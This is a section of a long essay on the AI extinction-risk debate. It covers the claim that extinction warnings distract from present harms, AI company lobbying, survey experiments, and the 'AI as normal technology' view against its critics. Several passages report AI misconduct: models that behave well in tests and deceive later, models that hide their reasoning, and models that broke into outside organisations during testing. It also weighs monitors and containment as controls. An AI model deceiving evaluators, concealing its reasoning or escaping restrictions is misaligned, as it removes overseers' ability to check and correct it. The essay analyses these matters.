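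Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the pause letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that its "fearmongering and AI hype" steered discussion towards imaginary machines and away from exploited workers, the mass theft of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. The letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs, but mostly as future risks. Gebru and her co-authors also argued that phrases in the letter such as "powerful digital minds" make the machine sound responsible for harms that are the fault of the people who built it.

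Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, one of the four a vice-president at Google, explained in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* how extinction warnings could distract from other problems. They pointed out that governments pass only so many laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also copy each other's worries, so a frightening subject can crowd out the rest. The four objected to making extinction risk a global priority, but did not want research on it to stop. They thought most of the researchers raising the alarm were sincere but had not considered the side effects.

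Calo connects the distraction claim to money. Companies would have to spend heavily to fix biased systems or cut their energy use, whereas he expected action on extinction to amount to "vague whitepapers", some workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but it looks less likely to be right now that the proposals include a temporary ban on improving models, which would cost the companies far more than a bias audit.

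### What a sincere warner would do differently

An executive who invented a danger to sell a product would have little reason to mention it before the product existed. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander points to a 62-page conversation from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he was thinking about how to get rival organisations to cooperate on safety as their number grew. He was asking for much the same thing in September 2026.

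Someone who issued warnings only for profit would also probably stop once the warnings lost them money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, began campaigning about AI risk in 2023. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for years. If financial interest made people predict doom, LeCun should be predicting it too. He runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried.

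Alexander concludes that the marketing, incumbency and distraction stories are all "clearly false". He gives good evidence that the people issuing the warnings are not lying, but Calo, Serazio and Seymour do not accuse them of lying, and a belief that Amodei has held since 2013 can still help to sell shares in 2026.

There is little evidence on whether extinction warnings help AI companies attract investors or customers. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, a year of prominent warnings, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings caused the growth. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have attracted both the money and the worry. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, so the companies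 seem to sell convenience in their advertising. They could still make a different pitch to investors, who may care more about a technology's ultimate power than about help with email.

Lazar and colleagues proposed shutting down data centres as a test of sincerity, and none of the big companies has done so. But a sincere executive might keep them running in the belief that less careful rivals would carry on. Seymour sees this excuse as part of how the hype works, because it turns the danger into a reason to fund the company that warns of it. A more useful test would be whether a company acts against its own commercial interests in ways that help its competitors, such as by delaying a model or supporting a law that applies only to the largest developers.

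### What companies have lobbied for

Most of the reported lobbying by AI companies opposes regulation, which counts against the claim that they warn of extinction to obtain rules that protect them. In the first half of 2026 the leading American AI companies spent record sums on lobbying in Washington and tried to limit regulation, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a summary of a Financial Times report. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes AI companies asking the US government for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation, and linking the request to rivalry with China. Calo noted that Altman warned OpenAI would leave Europe if the rules there became too burdensome.

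Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, so the company that spent the most on lobbying has not been one of the most prominent in warning of extinction.

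Anthropic fits the incumbency claim better than the others. It has given $40 million to Public First Action, a super PAC that supports new safeguards, Geoff Earle reported in the New York Post (*Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, 2026). A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). Some members of Congress suspect that Anthropic is using safety to shut out its competitors. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis told Earle. Anthropic's leaked AI bill provoked a backlash in October, and Gold's *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*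 (2026) described the company as on the defensive.

But other large AI companies are spending against Anthropic. In one New York race between two Democrats, groups affiliated with Anthropic ran a $10 million effort that included support for the state assemblyman Alex Bores. He lost to a colleague who benefited from attacks on him by Leading the Future, a group linked to OpenAI. The heads of both companies had signed the same one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. An industry using fear of extinction to obtain protective laws would be unlikely to pay to defeat a candidate who might vote for them. Anthropic could still be seeking an advantage for itself, and OpenAI might oppose rules that would help its closest rival.

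The contents of the proposed rules could settle this in a way that the amounts spent can't. A costly licence for every developer would protect large firms from small ones. So might a ban on releasing models for anyone to download and modify. Richards and colleagues warned that limits of this kind could hinder efforts to prevent monopolies. A law that applies only to the most expensive models does the opposite, because start-ups are exempt. In 2024 California's legislature passed roughly this kind of bill, which dealt with catastrophic risk from the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it overlooked smaller ones. The bill's supporters were not obviously trying to keep small companies out.

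Companies can also make accusations of "regulatory capture" to stop a rule they dislike, a tactic that a text on LessWrong calls "reverse regulatory capture." A member of Congress who hears the charge would therefore need to know who is making it and how much the rule would cost them.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from articles in the popular press. One was a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, which, in a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the team had a stake in the answer. Their reconstruction runs as follows:

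1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - a. Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
   - b. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
   - c. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - d. Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

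*Conclusion:* Talk of existential risk distracts from addressing those harms.

The argument is valid, meaning that anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. The premises are almost entirely empirical. For each part of premise 1, a critic needs evidence that what it describes is happening and that talk of extinction causes it. Premise 2 is also empirical, despite looking like a point of logic. It assumes that whatever goes to one problem is lost to the other.

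The paper found little of that evidence. Investment did rise, but no one has shown that warnings caused it. Executives are prominent in policy discussions, but so are academics, and tobacco and energy executives dominated discussions of their own industries by playing down risks. The paper also did not find that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline because a present failure was hurting the brand.

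The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms most needs evidence from legislation. California Governor Gavin Newsom, however, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there can be some trade-off between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent a loss of control. But they conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported".

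That verdict on the available evidence seems right, though some of the examples are limited. One embarrassing image generator is weak evidence of how companies talk. The laws show that politicians still dealt with present harms, but not how much more they might have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. But the critics made the causal claim, so it was mostly up to them to provide evidence for it.

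The reconstruction also leaves out a simpler argument from Richards and colleagues, which is that regulators have limited time, and time they spend on runaway machines would otherwise have gone to problems such as facial recognition. This argument doesn't depend on hype, dominant executives or scheming companies. Testing it would require finding out what the regulators would otherwise have worked on, which might have been facial recognition or something unrelated to AI, such as fisheries policy.

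### What readers of extinction headlines still worried about

One part of the distraction claim, that people who hear about extinction care less about present harms, is easy to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced each sample for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

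They assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, the first about AI as an existential threat, the second about its immediate risks, and the third about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that tone and political slant would not differ between groups.

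Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures, depending on the experiment: how capable AI is of causing the outcome (capability), how likely the outcome is within ten years (likelihood), and how significant it would be if it happened (impact). The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant at the 5% level after adjusting for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

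| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
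| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point out of five. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in February they raised it. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

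One result suggests that extinction warnings may distract from immediate harms. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi ran the June experiment partly to check earlier results, and they did not find the drop again. The published June figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall of 0.42 points among those participants would be very hard to reconcile with the data. But half the May participants were British and all the June participants were American, so nobody has repeated the test in Britain.

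Participants gave existential risks, meaning the end of humanity, about the same impact score as immediate risks such as biased software. Perhaps people use the top of a ten-point scale for anything serious, or did not take the existential statements literally. Either way, the scores are a poor guide to how participants would trade off one risk against the other.

The experiments are the best evidence on individual attitudes, and they count clearly against the idea that scary headlines drive out ordinary worries. But they measure what people think after reading five short items, and a year of alarming news might affect people differently. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas a government with a limited budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, takes the result as evidence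 against distraction in individual minds but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted. Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

The same experiments could help test the claim that extinction warnings are marketing. Participants also rated AI's capability to bring benefits. If the warnings work as advertising, people who read them should have rated that capability higher than the control group did. Hoes and Gilardi were studying distraction and did not address this prediction, but they have made their data public, so someone else could check it with little effort.

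### Funding, laws and news space

The evidence about institutions is patchier. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, point out that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to research on AI safety and alignment. Groups that work on present harms usually receive much less. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years.

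The contrast shows a large imbalance in funding, but it doesn't show that money was diverted. That would be true only if the $336 million would otherwise have gone to work on bias or surveillance, and a funder mainly interested in catastrophe might have spent it on pandemics instead. The Ford grant, made a few months after the extinction statement, was worth about four times as much per year as the foundation's previous one to the same group. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Swoboda and colleagues report that AI ethics organisations kept their funding and that public interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew. But foundations plan grants months ahead, so the 2023 figures may be too early to show a change in priorities.

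Loi and colleagues also object to privileged access to lawmakers. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that people worried about extinction had access to lawmakers. Showing that this access distracted Heinrich from present harms would also require comparing what he did about those harms before and after the adviser arrived.

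According to the most recent count, by the think tank American Action Forum, members of the current US Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI. The group classes about half of them as aimed at "mitigating harms", according to POGO. That category may include extinction as well as fraud, so the count is only weak evidence that extinction warnings haven't taken legislative time from other harms. Someone could sort the bills by the harm they address and compare the mix before and after May 2023 or September 2026. Critics have a better example in international meetings. Swoboda and colleagues concede that Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, though they think this was natural for a meeting about global problems.

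The distraction claim may be most plausible for news space, because a front page has room for only a few stories. Marcus, who thinks AI's present harms are real, complained in September 2026 that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse. But it is hard to know what a newspaper would have printed instead, since an editor who drops an interview about extinction may replace it with a story about facial recognition or about an election.

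At least one prominent critic, Arvind Narayanan, has changed his mind about the distraction argument. He wrote the 2023 objection with Lazar and Howard, but after the Zurich study appeared, he said he had been wrong and had thought so for more than a year. He distinguished between individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi had tested, and the coalitions that lobby for laws, but thought the feared distraction had not happened in either. In his view, people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's executive order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

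### Whether the two concerns help each other

Narayanan's observation is close to the usual reply to the distraction claim, that the two concerns support each other. Rules made for one danger often help with another. Gebru and colleagues want companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs, which anyone judging whether a model might escape control would also want. Swoboda and colleagues add that a larger range of possible harms strengthens the case for regulating now, and that rules against present harms may also reduce existential risks.

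Calo agrees that people could in theory attend to both present harms and extinction risk, but says that in practice money and attention run out. He notes that the 2023 statement itself asked for extinction to be a "priority", which implies ranking something else lower. Richards and colleagues think that work on present harms mostly helps with future risks, but not the reverse. They say that teaching people to resist manipulation by today's chatbots would also be useful against a superintelligence, whereas preparing for a superintelligence may do little for someone whom a biased system has refused a loan. For example, making researchers fill in questionnaires about whether their work adds to existential risk could take time from asking whether it can be reproduced or reinforces social bias.

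Loi and colleagues accept that safety research and work on present harms could in principle inform each other. They say this "breaks down" when people treat existential risk as categorically more important, and they blame longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. On this view, if extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, even a 1% chance of it counts as a loss of ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive, and outweighs any present injustice. They argue that a longtermist may support a law against biased hiring software but will always give it up when it conflicts with reducing existential risk.

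This is a fair description of the arithmetic, but it applies to fewer of the people giving warnings than Loi and colleagues imply. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% implies an expected loss of over 800 million lives, counting only people alive today. Anyone who accepts his estimate has reason to put extinction first even if they give no weight to future generations, and Loi and colleagues would presumably make it a high priority too if they believed the number. But they think such numbers mean little, and regard them as personal judgements about something that has never happened, presented with a precision that hides how little anyone knows.

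## The view that AI is an ordinary technology and extinction talk is speculative

Loi and colleagues' distrust of extinction estimates is part of a broader argument that AI will change society roughly as earlier inventions did, and that nobody yet knows enough about extinction by AI to debate it usefully. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

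The two count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They expect AI to have profound effects over decades, with people remaining in control. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that decides its own future.

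### How a new model changes society

An advance in AI has to pass through several stages before it affects many people. The first, which Narayanan and Kapoor call invention, is the development of new methods. Someone then has to turn a method into a useful product, and people and firms have to adopt the product and reorganise their work around it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives software as an example. Large language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and much later everyone may have software tailored to their needs.

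The later stages can take far longer than the invention. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because they had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but developers of self-driving cars needed two decades because they couldn't safely let cars learn from millions of crashes. Hospitals that bought a tool for predicting sepsis found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Its developers had trained it on records that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which could show that the doctor already suspected sepsis.

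Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better tools and more knowledge let them alter the climate, which their ancestors could not do. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they compare a future AI system with people using AI, and they doubt that the system would outperform those people in many fields.

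Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep growing indefinitely. Many people who fear superintelligence assume that such a system would gain power sooner or later, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power, and most of their methods come from ordinary engineering. A program gets access only to what its task requires. Automatic cut-offs stop it when it crosses a safety limit, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Auditors check it before release, and monitors watch it afterwards.

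Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions will mostly adopt such precautions because a badly controlled system is bad for business. In a famous thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make as many as it can. They reply that if a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. Companies do sometimes compete by neglecting safety, as American steamboat and meatpacking firms once did, but regulators ended those races by making companies bear the costs. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulation has worked less well for social media, partly because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission from an argument about catastrophe.

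A more cunning system might behave well in tests and badly once it had power. The essay calls such deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", arguing that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. Events in 2026 have weakened this part of the case most. Deception may well be an engineering problem, but "mere" looks too dismissive now that Mills's sources have described unreleased models that sometimes hide their reasoning. The guide's claim that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed" is also harder to defend, since Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during testing.

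### Preparing for shocks

Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to nonproliferation, which means restricting who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. Resilience policies are designed on the assumption that someone will eventually leak, steal or independently build a dangerous model, which would defeat nonproliferation. Governments would check orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, and companies would pay researchers to report security flaws. Most of these measures would also help against human attackers, even if the feared AI were never built.

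The essay acknowledges that the two approaches conflict in places. Making powerful AI widely available helps defenders and prevents a few companies from controlling it, but it could also make a superintelligence impossible to contain. The essay expresses doubt that compromise will work on such questions. It predicts more agreement on transparency rules, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, which would be useful whichever side turned out to be right.

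### The case against extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has three ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability estimate, and that none of them works for extinction by AI. This argument is separate from the view that AI is an ordinary technology, so a person could accept it and still expect AI to transform the world next year.

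One way to estimate a risk is to count similar events, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call the similar cases a reference class, and extinction by AI has none. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

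With a reliable theory, researchers can estimate the risk of an event that has never been recorded. For example, no one has recorded an asteroid strike that threatened civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. AI risk depends on future inventions and political choices, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

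That leaves personal judgement, which people might reasonably trust if the forecaster had a good record. But a record on common events reveals almost nothing about how someone judges very rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other never reports less than 1%, and so calls a one-in-a-million danger a one-in-a-hundred danger. The calculation then runs as follows:

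- If true probabilities fall evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters disagree about only 1 event in 100.
- On those events their average scores differ by something like 0.01 under the logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts. Across all events the gap is therefore about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001.
- After N forecasts, luck still moves the difference between their average scores by about √(0.1/N).
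- Luck shrinks well below the gap only when N reaches about 100 million. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it takes about a trillion forecasts.

Forecasters make too few predictions for anyone to notice if they exaggerate rare dangers, even ten-thousandfold. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives unsure forecasters a reason to round up, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives an event zero probability and then sees it happen. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that other biases raise estimates too, because people who believe AI could change the world are more likely to work on it, and among those worried about safety, a high p(doom) can become a way to show commitment.

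They therefore regard talk of extinction probabilities as a fault in the debate itself. In their view, experts express vague fears as exact-looking numbers, which politicians then translate back into vague fears. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. The two authors strongly disagree with the 2023 extinction statement but call it "admirably blunt" because it contains no figures. Their deeper, political objection is that a government that restricts what people may build should give them a reason they could accept, and a stranger's hunch does not qualify, even when expressed as a percentage.

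Other writers have tried to defend putting numbers on extinction risk. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) combines several imperfect comparisons into a starting estimate of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070. Freitas-Groff sees this as a non-speculative reason for concern, but a sceptic could equally cite the width of the range as proof that the comparisons settle nothing. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, argues that giving probabilities makes people accountable, because others can see who is consistently right about AI progress. That is a good argument for forecasting next year's models, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support doing, but it fails for extinction for the reason the calculation shows.

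Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes a middle position. He agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophe and that expert judgement may be the best guide available, but points out that analysts can express uncertainty in ways other than a single probability. That seems right, and using those methods would let a government take the danger seriously without claiming to have measured it.

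### Old certainties about the future

Confident forecasts of a technological turning point are more than a century old. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace them to the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling and used this to derive a "Law of Acceleration". Adams later applied the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

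In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared that a technological singularity, a point after which human affairs would be unrecognisable, was certain to come. He thought the process that would produce it could not yet be predicted and was "not important". The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a more careful account. He accepted that every technology eventually stops improving, but argued that each successor improves faster, so overall progress stays exponential. He traced this pattern back to the Big Bang, put the singularity in the mid-2040s and called it humanity's "destiny". AI researchers have been overconfident over shorter periods too. In 1956 the organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College hoped that ten people could make significant progress on machine intelligence in two months.

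Fisher and Severini conclude that people who disagree about AI's future disagree mostly about how history works, and that technical experts have no special authority on that question. Hinton has said something similar, attributing his own worry partly to being "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in an inevitable breakthrough encourages a race to achieve it first. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) more bluntly classify much writing about AGI as "speculative non-fiction".

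The history is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls superintelligence inevitable. It is a weaker reason to distrust Hubinger or Amodei, who give probabilities. Fisher and Severini themselves separate claims of certainty from Bostrom's more modest claim that a transformation was likely if current trends continued and superintelligence proved feasible. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a long-range forecast from history. They assume that AI will spread like electricity, and that assumption could be as wrong as one about coal.

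*Why do we need social singularity?* supports them on one point. It objects that recent scenarios of gradual catastrophe describe societies that put up no serious opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. But its author, Petr Jedlička, still thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social rupture, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank when every customer withdraws their money at once.

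### When ignorance is a reason to act

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay gives "speculative" an unusual meaning. They call a risk speculative if it might really be zero and further research could show whether it is, so they do not quite deny that an unprecedented risk can be large. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and more measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on choices that nobody has made yet.

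By that definition, calling a risk speculative is a reason to study it urgently. Astronomers tracked the asteroid 2024 YR4 while its path was uncertain. The comparison is imperfect because observing an asteroid does not bring it closer. One way to find out whether people can control a much more capable AI system is to build one, and by then the danger may already have arrived.

The evidence dilemma in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, between acting too early and waiting too long, is hard to escape. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged the danger of waiting at the start of their 2024 essay, writing that by the time there is concrete evidence, "it may be too late".

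Some people who see AI as an ordinary technology propose resilience, which means limiting damage and recovering from it. This is a good answer to many risks. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records, for example, is safer from hackers whether or not they use AI. But humanity can't recover from extinction, so resilience helps with that risk only if it stops smaller failures from growing into it.

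One reader commented under the same essay to ask how, if forecasts of AI risk are worthless, the authors could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. Their partial answer is that people who want to limit others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a respectable political principle for deciding who has to justify a restriction, but it doesn't reduce the underlying risk.

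### The fastest adopters

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Alexander, disputes the argument about slow adoption. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint article by both camps in Asterisk, the forecasters expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, possibly including superintelligence and tiny automated factories, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year economic growth.

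*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Doctors can consult a chatbot without waiting for a hospital to buy a system, and the paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites a 2024 survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The questions differ, but the two sides still disagree about how doctors were already using AI, as well as about the next few decades.

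The group's best point is that AI labs may be the most important early adopters. They know how to use the technology, face little regulation and can put a new model to work on the next one the same day. If that produces superintelligence inside a company, slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not have delayed the development that mattered. The group also thinks it is a mistake to extend the proposed speed limits from today's AI to all possible AI. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so driving evidently doesn't require two decades of experience. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, similarly objects that a technology may have gradual effects at first and still turn out to be unlike any before it.

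AI's mathematical results in 2026 make the speed of research harder to dismiss. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

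Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would far surpass people at relatively few real-world mental tasks, as it does at chess. Mathematical proof now looks like one of them, and it is a much bigger exception than chess. But their main argument still holds, because a computer can check a proof without involving patients, voters or traffic. AI's results in mathematics would seriously weaken that argument only if AI research could be checked in a similar way. Some of it can, such as whether a program runs faster, but a computer may not be able to check whether a question is worth asking or a result is meaningful.

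### What changed by November 2026

The position has shifted in stages. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate AI research and so help build better successors. They said that even if AI reached that point, external obstacles would prevent it from leading to superintelligence. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did achieve self-improvement.

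In 2026 they replied to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted their economics but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* concedes that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", so the slow adoption that may protect an accountant's job won't protect a power station from hackers. Against hackers, they rely on defenders having equally good tools. Programs that search automatically for security flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and software became safer partly because defenders used them too. They admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk this time, but they still object to keeping advanced models scarce because they think it would gain at most a few months.

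Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated this view most fully on 10 November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation called STABL. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and say they take recursive self-improvement seriously. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from AI. They give the example of medicine, where enthusiasts predict that AI will soon cure nearly every disease and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years but want to know how to make them faster.

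They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They cite "a growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended work. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This result is useful evidence about late 2026 but may not hold for long, and the team plans to repeat the tests with newer models.

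This is less of a reversal than it may sound, because the 2025 essay already said that its argument would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. The authors' view of institutions changed more. In 2025 they described existing rules and controls as layers of protection against a misaligned system. By November they were saying that institutions needed "serious reforms". The reason given in the reply to Thompson is that resilience requires legislators, agencies and many private organisations to work together, which the US federal government is not good at. If the institutions that are supposed to set the pace can't keep up, a normal technology could still do catastrophic damage.

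### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Much of the news people cite fits both views. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect ordinary economic growth in 2026, but the AI Futures Project also expects progress to look continuous until AI takes over AI research. A disappointing model should not change anyone's view, and neither should an impressive one, according to the guide.

Open-ended research is a better test. If expert reviewers start accepting papers that AI agents produced without human direction, and the labs' progress then accelerates sharply, the AI Futures Project will have been right about the most important step in its argument. If AI does most of the research but progress stays steady because experiments and computing power remain scarce, that would favour the normal technology view.

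Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A series of public tournaments could test the forecasting claim within a few years, but someone would first have to define how large a lead counts as meaningful. The persuasion claim is harder to test ethically. Researchers have measured whether a chatbot can persuade someone to give a £20 bonus to charity, but this is weak evidence of whether it could persuade an engineer to disable a safety system.

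Researchers could test the proposed limits on how fast AI is adopted by looking at its use in consequential decisions, rather than at how many millions of people ask chatbots for recipes. If hospitals let a new model prescribe drugs unsupervised within months of its release, that would be strong evidence against the limits, while years of cautious trials would support them.

The most relevant evidence on catastrophic risk is how often ordinary security measures contain increasingly capable models. Several years without serious escapes, confirmed by outside inspectors, should make people who fear a catastrophe less worried. Repeated break-ins by models whose access developers had properly restricted would undermine the claim that people can control AI without first solving alignment. The July 2026 break-ins are weaker evidence against that claim because some guardrails were switched off.

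The two sides also make predictions over different timescales. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years, so its central forecast will have failed if this hasn't begun by 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor speak of decades, so they could still be wrong about later years even if nothing happens by 2035.

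## The view that the public will not engage with extinction warnings

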